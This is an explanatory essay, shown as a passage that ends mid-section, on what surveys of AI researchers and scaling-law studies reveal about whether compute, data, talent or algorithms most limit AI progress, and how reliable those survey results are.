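# What practitioner surveys show about the bottlenecks to AI progress, and how far they can be trusted

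## What a bottleneck is, and why compute and data are thought to be the main ones

A bottleneck in artificial intelligence (AI) is the input whose shortage most limits progress, so a little more of it would help more than a little more of anything else. Much writing on AI treats compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems, as the main bottleneck, with data close behind. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University called this the "predominant narrative" and noted its appeal to governments, which can subsidise compute at home and restrict it abroad. The United States, for example, controls exports of high-end computing technology, and proposals for a National AI Research Resource would put $2.25 billion towards access to compute, according to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024).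 Private budgets are far larger. *Our latest work*, a list of reports by the research institute Epoch AI, describes OpenAI's Stargate data centres as a $500 billion initiative.

People who build AI systems often give a different answer. When Gelles and colleagues asked US researchers in 2022 what they would spend the money on first if their project's budget doubled, about half chose hiring people and about a fifth chose compute. *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* (Bhatia, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of practitioners by Prolific, a company that supplies human feedback (ratings, corrections and expert reviews) to AI developers. Cost came last among the challenges those practitioners named.

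These answers contradict the usual view only if both are about the same thing. A researcher may be thinking of a single project, while a government may be thinking of the whole field. "Cost" may mean the hourly price of using a chip or the entire bill. And an input that accounts for most of the progress of the last ten years is not always the one a team needs next.

### The inputs

An April 2023 CSET data brief says AI progress depends on talented researchers, well-designed algorithms, quality datasets and powerful hardware. Developers measure compute in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours. GPUs are the type of chip that does most AI training. Data includes the text, images and recordings a model learns from, and the human feedback developers use to correct it. Talent means the people who design, build and test the systems.

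Algorithms are the methods by which a system learns. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures their improvement by how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability. Under that definition, a new way of filtering the training data counts as an improvement in algorithms, though an engineer could equally call it better data.

Other lists, such as TIME's and OpenAI's from 2018, include compute, data and algorithms but not people. But people write the algorithms and assemble the datasets, so a manager who cannot find a good engineer and an economist who credits progress to algorithms may be describing the same shortage. Human feedback is similarly ambiguous. It is a kind of data, but a developer who lacks good feedback on medical answers may be short of doctors. Compute contributes to progress in two ways, because researchers use it both to train the finished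 model and to run the experiments through which they find better algorithms.

### The scaling assumption

The scaling assumption is the belief that AI progress comes mainly from using more compute and data. Four texts published between 2018 and 2022 did much to establish it.

The earliest is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, also known as "AI and Compute". They estimated how many arithmetic operations were used to train well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the days of training and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. They found that compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every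 3.4 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would have given only a 12-fold increase, according to the original post as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough for measuring growth this large.

Better chips explained only part of this growth. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI charted compute partly because it is "unusually quantifiable", while algorithms and data are hard to track. It also listed important results that had needed very little compute. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). A translation system in the same analysis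 used 79, nearly 900 times as much.

The rate did not last. Carey (2018) pointed out within two months that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable, and a later forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. Training compute for the leading language models has still grown quickly, at five-fold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI (2026), compared with the roughly ten-fold a year that OpenAI had found for leading systems of all kinds.

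In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, made the historical argument for compute. He looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so a method that can use more of it will eventually overtake one that depends on what its designers know.

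Sutton's argument also suggests why researchers might see things differently. Available compute hardly changes over a typical project, so human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results, but massively more compute becomes available soon afterwards. If he is right, researchers who answer a survey with their current project in mind have good reason to rate expertise above compute, even though compute has mattered more over the history of the field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*. He saw in the essay a way of thinking common among newer entrants to the field, who would rather put massive computing power behind a learning network than design a specialised structure for the task.

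*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula, which neither of these texts does. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from the amounts of the inputs. The paper measures performance by the loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss falls as a power law, which means that each time an input doubles, the loss drops by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute, if developers divide it well, by a little over 3%.

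Under such a law, returns are reliable but diminish steeply. Halving the loss through compute alone would take about 20 doublings, a million-fold increase, and the trend would have to hold all the way. Kaplan and colleagues did not expect it to, since no model can predict natural language perfectly. Still, a developer who can predict roughly how much ten times the compute will reduce the loss can justify a budget for it, whereas no similar curve exists for hiring ten more researchers.

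Each of these relationships also carries a condition. It holds, in the paper's words, "when not bottlenecked by the other two". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the dependence in a form that makes this easy to see:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the researchers' training runs. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. If a developer keeps enlarging the model without adding data, the second term shrinks towards zero but the third stays the same, so extra compute then barely lowers the loss unless the data grows too.

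Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

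The researchers then tested their rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison involves only two large runs, as the researchers acknowledged, but it directly tests a prediction.

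This result from Hoffmann and colleagues made data a likely limit. They estimated that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, roughly 70 times as many as most large models had used at the time. Kaplan and colleagues had already found a milder version of the problem. Their equations implied that compute-efficient training would eventually need more data than it used, perhaps at around a trillion tokens, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

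A dataset's usefulness depends on its quality as well as its size. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets help only when the data is good, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which models trained on better data needed fewer tokens per parameter. Selecting good data takes skilled people, so a data shortage can again be partly a shortage of talent.

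The assumption that compute and data are the main bottlenecks grew out of the scaling laws, but it goes further than they do. The laws relate loss to parameters, tokens and compute for a given type of model trained by a competent team. Neither research team varied the skill of its staff, so the results cannot show whether talent or compute matters more. Kaplan and colleagues also left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on the tasks people care about.

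### Levels, costs and adoption

An input can be scarce at one level and plentiful at another. In a single project, the bottleneck may be a missing dataset or an engineer who has left. In an organisation, it is whatever managers have to ration between projects. A company may have enough chips for all its approved work because it turned down the proposals that needed more, so the teams doing that work feel no shortage. For the field as a whole, the bottleneck is whatever limits the best systems that anyone can build. One project can relieve a shortage of engineers by hiring from another, but this does not increase the number of engineers in the field.

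Gelles and colleagues recognised the distinction. They accepted that compute constrains progress on "foundation models", the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, but argued that this affects a small minority of researchers. Musser (2023), the lead author of CSET's report on the same survey, concluded that policy should suit the AI field as a whole, and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is a sound objection to a programme meant to help most researchers. It is weaker as a claim about the pace of AI, because a few frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general models of their time, can set that pace while employing a small fraction of the people in the field. Counting researchers gives each of them equal weight, even though some affect the most capable systems far more than others.

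Discussions of cost also need to distinguish price, access and total project cost. The price of compute is what one GPU-hour costs. Access is whether a team can get the hours at all, given waiting lists, internal quotas or export controls. Total project cost is price multiplied by quantity, plus salaries, data and other expenses. These three can move in different directions. Suppose a team rents 10,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, for $20,000. If the price halves and the team uses four times as many hours, its bill doubles to $40,000. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year while the compute used rose five-fold, which implies that a unit of compute became about 30% cheaper each year.

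Factors other than price can also limit access to compute. If a company is barred from buying advanced chips, more money may not solve the problem, and a university researcher with free use of a campus cluster may still wait weeks for a turn. So a practitioner who ranks cost last among their difficulties may still be short of compute. Someone else may pay the bill, or the team may have chosen work that fits the chips it has.

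Progress in AI, where systems become able to do new things, is also separate from adoption, where firms put existing systems to use. If a retailer's chatbot project stalls because its customer records are disorganized, that is a bottleneck to adoption, but it has little effect on how soon a better model appears. In a survey of companies using AI, the software company Notion (2026) reported that 40% of respondents regularly let cost shape how ambitiously they use it, and another 36% sometimes did. These answers concern the cost of running AI tools, so they aren't evidence for or against claims about what limits the training of the next model.

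### Past contribution and marginal value

The marginal value of an input is what one more unit of it would add now, which can be very different from what the input has contributed so far. Suppose, for illustration, that the output of AI research is C^0.6 × L^0.4, where C is compute and L is the number of researchers. Then 1% more compute raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more researchers raises it by about 0.4%.

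Suppose that over some period compute grew 100-fold and the number of researchers 4-fold. The growth in compute multiplied output by 100^0.6, or about 15.8, and the growth in researchers multiplied it by 4^0.4, or about 1.7, so output grew nearly 28-fold. Because the two effects multiply, economists compare their contributions by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Compute contributes 0.6 × ln 100, or about 2.76, and researchers contribute 0.4 × ln 4, or about 0.55. Compute therefore accounts for about 83% of the growth in log output.

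Suppose a team working under the same formula spends $100,000 on compute and $50,000 on staff. Another $1,000 would buy 1% more compute, which would raise output by 0.6%. Spent on staff, the same $1,000 would buy 2% more staff time and raise output by 0.8%, a third more. This team should therefore hire first, even though compute was by far the larger source of past growth.

The result depends on what the team already has. If it were spending $60,000 on compute instead of $100,000, the next dollar would do more good if spent on compute. The result also depends on the unit. A 1% increase in compute still helps more than a 1% increase in staff, but an extra dollar helps more when spent on staff because the team spends so much less on it. The size of the new budget matters as well. If the team's budget doubled from $150,000 to $300,000, the best division would be $180,000 for compute and $120,000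 for staff. The team would buy staff time first, but $80,000 of the new money, slightly more than half, would go to compute.

In the formula, extra staff can also partly make up for a lack of compute, but this is not always possible in real projects. If a model is too large for the chips a team can get, and nobody knows how to shrink it, hiring another person may not help until more chips arrive. When inputs cannot replace one another, the scarce one is a bottleneck in the strictest sense, and an input's share of past growth does not show whether it will be the scarce one.

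Gelles and colleagues asked the same researchers how much compute had driven AI progress over the past decade and what they would buy first with twice the budget. A researcher could answer "compute" to the first question and "people" to the second without contradicting themselves.

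## The 2022 survey of US researchers about their own projects

Both questions come from a survey that CSET ran in the summer of 2022. Gelles and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had asked AI researchers directly about the constraints on their own work. CSET published the first results in a 2023 report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, and Gelles and colleagues presented a further analysis at AAAI 2024, a leading AI conference. The last invitations went out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answers predate the rush into large language models that followed.

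### How CSET ran the survey

The sampling frame, the list of people the survey could invite, had two parts. The first was 27,172 people who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while working at a US institution, and whose email addresses the team could find. Two team members told AIhub in *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that the team had worried academics would greatly outnumber people from industry on such a list. The team therefore added people from LinkedIn who worked as AI or machine-learning engineers, or in technical jobs at 46 AI start-ups. It drew about 5,000 of these profiles at random and found email addresses for 3,894.

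The questionnaire began with a check that each person builds, develops, studies or maintains AI systems at least some of the time. It also contained 30 to 35 closed questions and one open one, and the median respondent took eight minutes. The team had refined the wording in interviews with researchers and sent pilot versions to random samples of 500 people before the main mailing in June.

In all, 410 people finished the questionnaire and 123 answered part of it, together under 2% of those on the list. Of those who finished, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 (3%) in government. Most of the industry group (84 people) worked for companies with more than 500 employees. Respondents could name several fields, and 151 chose computer vision, 143 natural language processing, 80 reinforcement learning and 72 robotics.

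Another 47 people answered after the CSET team shared the survey through its networks. The team left these answers out of the published analysis and reports that including them changes none of the core results. Research ethics rules prevent the team from releasing individual answers, so outsiders can inspect the questionnaire and the code but cannot rerun the analysis.

### Successful projects and doubled budgets

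Respondents first picked two projects from the previous five years, the one that had contributed most to their field and the one that had used the most compute. For 67% of them, these were the same project. They then rated how much several factors had mattered to the success of the project that had contributed most to their field. 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data".

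The 38-percentage-point gap between talent and compute probably exaggerates the difference. Any kind of skill counted as talent, but compute counted only in large amounts and data only if it was unique. A researcher whose project depended on a modest number of GPUs could fairly call large amounts of compute unimportant. A high rating also doesn't show that an input is scarce, since a team may owe its success to an engineer it already employs.

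The budget question comes closer to measuring marginal value. Given twice the budget for their current or latest AI project, 52% of respondents said they would have spent first on staff, about a fifth on more or better compute, and a similar share on collecting or cleaning data. The staff figure combines two answers, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers, so respondents had two ways to be counted under staff. A staffing answer would still rank above compute if the two were counted separately, because at least one of them must have drawn 26% or more.

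### Projects that researchers rejected, revised or abandoned

Gelles and colleagues also asked how often in the past two years respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. Respondents answered on a five-point scale. The team compared the answers with Mann-Whitney U tests, which check whether one set of ranked answers tends to be higher than another, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

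| Inputs compared | Rejecting a project | Revising a project | Abandoning a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and data | Data more often (p < .001) | Data more often (p < .001) | Data more often (p < .001) |
| Compute and researcher availability | Researchers more often (p < .001) | No clear difference (p = .773) | Researchers more often (p < .001) |
| Data and researcher availability | No clear difference (p = 1.0) | Data more often (p = .038) | No clear difference (p = .497) |

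Lack of data therefore disrupted projects more often than lack of compute in every case. A shortage of researchers stopped projects more often than lack of compute did, but did not clearly cause more revisions. The tests treat each pair of answers as coming from different people, although the same people gave both. Because one person's answers tend to be positively correlated, this usually makes real differences harder to detect. So the differences in the table are fairly reliable, but the finding of "no clear difference" between compute and researchers for revised projects is less reliable.

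Still, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. This makes sense, because a team short of GPUs can often train a smaller model or run fewer experiments, while missing data may rule out a project entirely. But one respondent complained that reviewers reject papers for having too few experiments when the reason is a lack of compute.

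### Past progress, future progress and government help

Respondents put compute first when asked about the whole field rather than their own projects. The survey asked how much they agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade, and that each would drive it over the next. The table gives the percentage who strongly agreed.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change in percentage points |
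|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| More support for AI work | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| A larger number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Respondents rated each factor separately, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 200%. Forty percent strongly expected compute to drive progress over the next decade, but the rest did not necessarily think it would stop mattering.

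Respondents ranked a larger number of researchers last among the drivers of AI progress over the next decade, although more than half said they would spend a larger budget on hiring first. A project leader can badly need one good engineer without believing that the field would advance faster with more people in it. Some respondents may also have attributed the contributions of skilled people to better algorithms.

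CSET itself was wary of the forecast for algorithms. A passage from the 2023 report, quoted in the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, says the answers could reflect researchers' own interests, because they tend to find progress through sheer computing power less interesting than progress that needs their creativity. The passage alludes to Sutton's essay and suggests that the field may not have fully absorbed its lesson. The same bias could affect the answers about talent, but it is less likely to affect answers about how often a project actually stopped.

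Compute also ranked high among the kinds of government support that respondents said would be useful. They could choose any of five options. Grants drew 325 choices, compute 268, data 238, technical staff 148, and guidelines, standards and frameworks 124. More respondents chose compute than data, even though lack of data had disrupted more projects. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer flexible help. Researchers can spend a grant on almost anything and run any computation on a public cluster, but a government dataset suits only certain projects, and they might have no say in choosing government technical staff. The options did not include hiring one's own researchers, though a grant could pay for that.

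Compute came up in 38 comments from the 85 people who answered the open question. Most of these comments were favourable, but eight people doubted that a compute-heavy programme would achieve much, and five doubted that public machines would stay accessible and up to date. Others asked for cleaner and better-maintained datasets, an easier way for foreign PhD graduates to stay in the country, or someone who could design a data-labelling process and explain it to machine-learning specialists. One wanted taxes spent on people, as an investment lasting 30 or 40 years, instead of on hardware that lasts three to five.

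### Why compute's rank changes

The published percentages show that many individual respondents, not just the sample as a whole, ranked compute differently from question to question. About 20% would have bought compute first if their budget had doubled, while 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. Subtracting the first figure from the second shows that at least 56% had revised a project for this reason but would still have spent the new money on something else first. By the same method, at least 39% strongly credited compute with the past decade's progress but would not have bought it first. Both minimums are approximate, because slightly different numbers of people answered each question.

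One person could consistently give all of these answers. A hypothetical robotics researcher with free but limited use of a university cluster might credit faster chips with much of her field's progress since 2012, while her own best project worked because a colleague knew how to calibrate the robot's arm. Last year she cut an experiment because the cluster was full. With twice the budget, she would still hire a programmer, because that would save her more time than extra GPU-hours. She would also accept free compute from the government.

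The size of the budget increase may also have affected the answers. A team can buy GPU-hours a few at a time, but it usually cannot hire just part of an engineer's time. Many small projects may therefore already buy the compute they can afford, but need a large increase before they can add a person. If so, respondents would be more likely to choose staff when asked about a doubled budget than when asked about an extra 5%. CSET did not ask about smaller increases.

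The questions about the past decade and the next are the better guide to the field as a whole. Compute ranked first for the past decade and fourth of five for the next.

### Academia and industry

Gelles and colleagues found less support than they expected for the common fear in AI policy that universities are falling behind companies in access to compute. They asked about the most compute-intensive project each respondent had worked on in the previous five years. Academics reported spending significantly less on compute than industry researchers (p < .001), but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours (p = .200).

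The team trusted the GPU-hour figures more than the dollar figures, partly because more respondents could supply them (332 against 261). Dollar figures may also understate how much compute academics use. On-site compute was used by 82% of academics, compared with 52% of industry researchers, and someone using hardware the university has already bought may report a cost of zero. Cloud companies also often give academics a discount.

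Yet GPU-hours are an uneven measure, as the team acknowledged, because chips differ so much in speed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU common in university labs, performs about 70 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, while an A100, a GPU built for data centres, performs about 310 trillion. An academic using RTX 3090s and an engineer using A100s could each report 1,000 GPU-hours, even though the engineer's chips did more than four times the work. Finding no significant difference between the groups also doesn't show that they are equal, particularly when only 120 of the complete responses came from people in industry.

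*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports a pronounced gap in compute use between industrial and academic labs, wider than the one CSET found. It also reports that academic-only teams make up a falling share of those working on compute-intensive subjects, especially foundation models. This is compatible with CSET's result if typical projects use similar amounts of compute in both sectors and a few companies run vastly larger ones. One of CSET's own respondents wrote that academia has "multiple orders of magnitude" less compute than the large technology firms. CSET's survey gave its 120 industry researchers equal weight, so it could miss a difference that depends on a handful of employers.

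Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years (p = .004). But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing to AI in the next decade. In the figures that Gilbert + Tobin cite, 70% of academics called better pay a significant factor in deciding whether to leave for industry, compared with 35% for better computing resources.

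### Heavy users

The amount of compute respondents used predicted their worries better than their place of work did. Respondents whose largest project had taken more GPU-hours were more concerned about having enough compute in future, and academics at the top of the range were the most concerned. Heavy users had also changed their plans more often for lack of compute and were more likely to attribute past and future progress to compute. According to CSET, they also chose compute as their first budget priority more often.

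So few respondents worked at the largest scales that Gelles and colleagues had to merge their top two categories, 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours and anything above that. The original training of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, took 1,000 GPUs for one day, or 24,000 GPU-hours. The merged category starts at about twice that much compute, and most of the sample had never run a project that large.

The link between compute use and worry about compute has at least two possible explanations. People who need a lot of compute may run short of it. Alternatively, two members of the team suggested to AIhub that researchers with little compute may have chosen work that does not require it. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. If the second is right, light users are less concerned because they have adapted, and more compute might still help them.

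Micah Musser also suggested at a public CSET discussion in May 2023 that the academics with the most compute probably work at elite universities and have more contacts in Washington, so policymakers may hear more about compute shortages than they would from a typical researcher. He called this speculative, and the survey did not test it.

### The policy argument and its main exception

CSET concluded that governments cannot use compute as an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress and should combine it with measures to develop talent. Musser proposed such measures in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (The Hill, 2023), including higher limits on skilled immigration in the short term and education and training programmes in the medium term. He also favoured grants that let researchers decide what to buy, except for well-curated datasets that only a government can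 assemble.

CSET warned that a subsidised compute programme open to everyone might mainly serve the people who already used the most compute, since they were also the keenest to get more, and so widen the gap it was meant to close. There is some evidence that public machines do attract a narrow group. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These researchers may want more compute, as CSET's argument implies, or they may have better support staff and know more about how to apply. If support and knowledge explain the difference, help with access could spread the benefits more widely.

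The main exception is foundation models, where Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute does hold back progress. At the CSET discussion, the moderator, Tim Hwang of the Institute for Progress, raised the objection that language models might be a small part of the field but still the most important. Musser questioned how much strategic value they had, pointing out that China's government had moved quickly to regulate them and that its economy, with more manufacturing and fewer services, might gain less from them. He also argued that governments normally fund basic research broadly, without trying to guess which branch will prove useful.

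His second reply concerns how to divide a science budget, not what limits the most capable systems. Research on foundation models has also grown since the survey. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers accepted at eight major conferences for terms related to foundation models. The share of papers that used such terms rose from 2% in 2022 to 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Most of this work would not need a frontier laboratory's budget, since only 13% of the foundation-model papers dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The rest mainly adapted or ran existing models. Still, the survey sampled researchers who published between 2016 and 2021, so it includes far fewer people who work with such models than the same method would find now.

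### Later surveys of researchers' hardware

Several later surveys asked researchers what hardware they have, but not how it compares in importance with staff or data. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, questioned 312 people in natural language processing and found disparities in compute by seniority and between academia and industry. Khandelwal and colleagues followed in April 2024 with a survey of academics across AI. They described Lee's as the only earlier compute survey in the field, apparently unaware of CSET's.

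Khandelwal and colleagues circulated their questionnaire for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions worldwide replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre GPUs. Some waited two or three days for GPUs, and 41% could not run one job across several machines.

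The survey's best-known figure is that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Most relied on machines their university owned, so the figure does not mean they had no compute. Owning is often cheaper. According to the paper, a server with eight A100s costs under $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000.

When asked how satisfied they were with their access to GPUs, 66% of respondents chose 3 or less on a five-point scale. The questionnaire defined a 3 as being able to run "many but not all" of the experiments they wanted to run, so this group includes people with fairly good access and people who could run almost nothing. The 50 respondents were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction.

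Khandelwal and colleagues found that two-thirds of academics were dissatisfied with their compute, while CSET found that few researchers would buy compute first. These findings can both be true, because Khandelwal and colleagues asked only about hardware. Someone who can't run every experiment they want may still need a colleague more than extra compute, and in the CSET survey three-quarters had revised projects for lack of compute. The years between the surveys may also explain some of the difference, but the samples are too different to measure how much.

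The second half of the same study shows that knowing which settings to use can partly make up for a lack of hardware. The team estimated how long several existing models would take to train on academic machines by timing a few training steps and multiplying. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s with default settings, it would take 41 days. By searching through combinations of known techniques for saving time and memory, the team cut this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, without changing the training recipe.

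But even at the best settings, the largest model in the study, Pythia-6.9B, would occupy the same four A100s for 170 days, far longer than most respondents could keep them. A group needs more chips for a model of that size, no matter who works there.

The latest large survey is by Hao and colleagues, who surveyed 229 first authors of 312 papers on foundation models and gave each a $20 gift card. They recruited through university mailing lists and social media, and nearly all the papers came from academics. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and one to four was the most common range in every year. Among accepted papers that reported a GPU count, the median was four, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more.

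The survey also found that papers document compute poorly. For 140 papers, the survey team could compare the published number of GPUs with the author's answer. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Respondents explained that they had used some GPUs for experiments left out of the final paper. Studies that rely on published figures therefore tend to undercount the compute behind a result, so on this point asking researchers works better than reading their papers.

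Hao and colleagues also compared academia and industry, as CSET had. They found little difference in resources between the sectors for most kinds of paper, but when they measured computing speed instead of counting GPUs, industry dominated the top of the range. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), an analysis of 13,921 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025, likewise found that a small group of papers accounted for much of the reported GPU capability. Differences in that capability explained little about which papers other researchers cited. However, citations measure influence among researchers, and a heavily cited paper may not make any system more capable.

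There is still little evidence on academics' access to compute. In 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still relied on a 2024 survey for its figures on GPUs and cloud budgets, and that survey's results match those of Khandelwal's fifty respondents.

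## Surveys on what drives the field and whether scaling will continue

CSET's respondents ranked compute first when they looked back over the whole field. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers a harder version of this question: how much less progress would the field have made over the past decade with less of each input?

The question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran with other researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Results from the December 2024 round came out in September 2026. The survey covers researchers from any country who have recently published at leading AI venues. It received 738 responses in 2022 from researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 2,778 in 2023, when it added four other venues. Most questions went to a random subset of participants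 to keep the questionnaire short. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions stayed almost the same from round to round.

### A decade with less of each input

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full wording of the question and the median answers. Participants estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed under each of five imagined changes to the past.

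| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of computing hardware | Cost falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training datasets | Half the effort to make them larger and more available | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much, in universities and companies | 35% |
| Researcher effort | Half as much, such as 500 researchers instead of 1,000 | 25% |

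Cheaper computing ranked first and researcher effort last. CSET's respondents said nearly the reverse about their own budgets that same summer, when about half would have hired first. But their views on the field fit this ranking, since they credited compute with past progress far more often than they credited a larger number of researchers.

The five medians can validly add up to 220% because progress can depend on several inputs at once. If a system needs chips and data in fixed proportions, halving either one halves the result, so those two losses alone add up to 100%, and a third necessary input would raise the total further. A median of 60% for cheaper computing therefore doesn't mean that cheaper computing caused 60% of the progress.

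A loss of only 25% from halving the number of researchers implies steeply diminishing returns, though the question's wording may have encouraged this answer. Participants imagined 500 researchers "of the same quality" in place of 1,000. In a busy field, several teams often pursue the same idea, so if one team had not existed, another might have found its result a little later.

Small returns to researcher effort can still matter if effort increases enough. If halving effort always cut progress by 25%, each doubling would add a third, and eight doublings (a 256-fold increase) would raise progress about tenfold. The same survey described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median participant gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Someone could accept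 it and still think that 500 fewer researchers would have made little difference, provided they expect AI to increase research labour by a factor of hundreds.

The items also differ in kind, because a manager can directly halve the effort spent on datasets but not progress in algorithms, which depends on researchers, funding and the compute for experiments. The effect of halving algorithmic progress therefore includes part of the effect of having fewer researchers. This may be why the median for algorithms was twice the median for researcher effort. CSET's results have the same ambiguity.

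The 2023 round repeated the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the fall in computing costs again ranked first, while researcher effort and progress in algorithms ranked last. CSET's respondents had ranked the same factors first and last for the past decade. The two groups of researchers therefore agree fairly well about what drove past progress, even though they answered differently worded questions.

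Algorithms tied for second place in 2022 but ranked last in 2023. The wider choice of venues probably did not cause the drop, since participants from the new venues gave similar forecasts to those from NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may have made scale seem more important than ingenuity. Chance could also explain the drop, as could extreme answers, which affect an average much more than a median. The ranking of algorithms is less certain than that of cheap computing, which came first both times.

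### The price of computing and the amount of it

In 2023, participants saw all five inputs as substantial contributors to progress. Grace and colleagues wrote that this fairly even spread "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the dominant driver. Two features of the question weaken this conclusion, and a third strengthens it.

One weakness is that the question is about the price of computing, not the amount developers use. Much of the growth OpenAI found in the largest training runs came from developers paying for more chips. A participant who believed that compute explained nearly all progress, but that bigger budgets had bought most of that compute, would give a moderate answer about prices and a high one about funding. Their answers would look evenly spread even though they thought compute was dominant.

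The inputs also overlap. Half the funding would have meant fewer GPUs as well as fewer staff, and larger datasets would have been less useful without the compute to train on them. A participant could count the same lost training run under prices, funding and datasets. To test whether compute dominates, a survey would need a question about total compute that holds staff and data constant.

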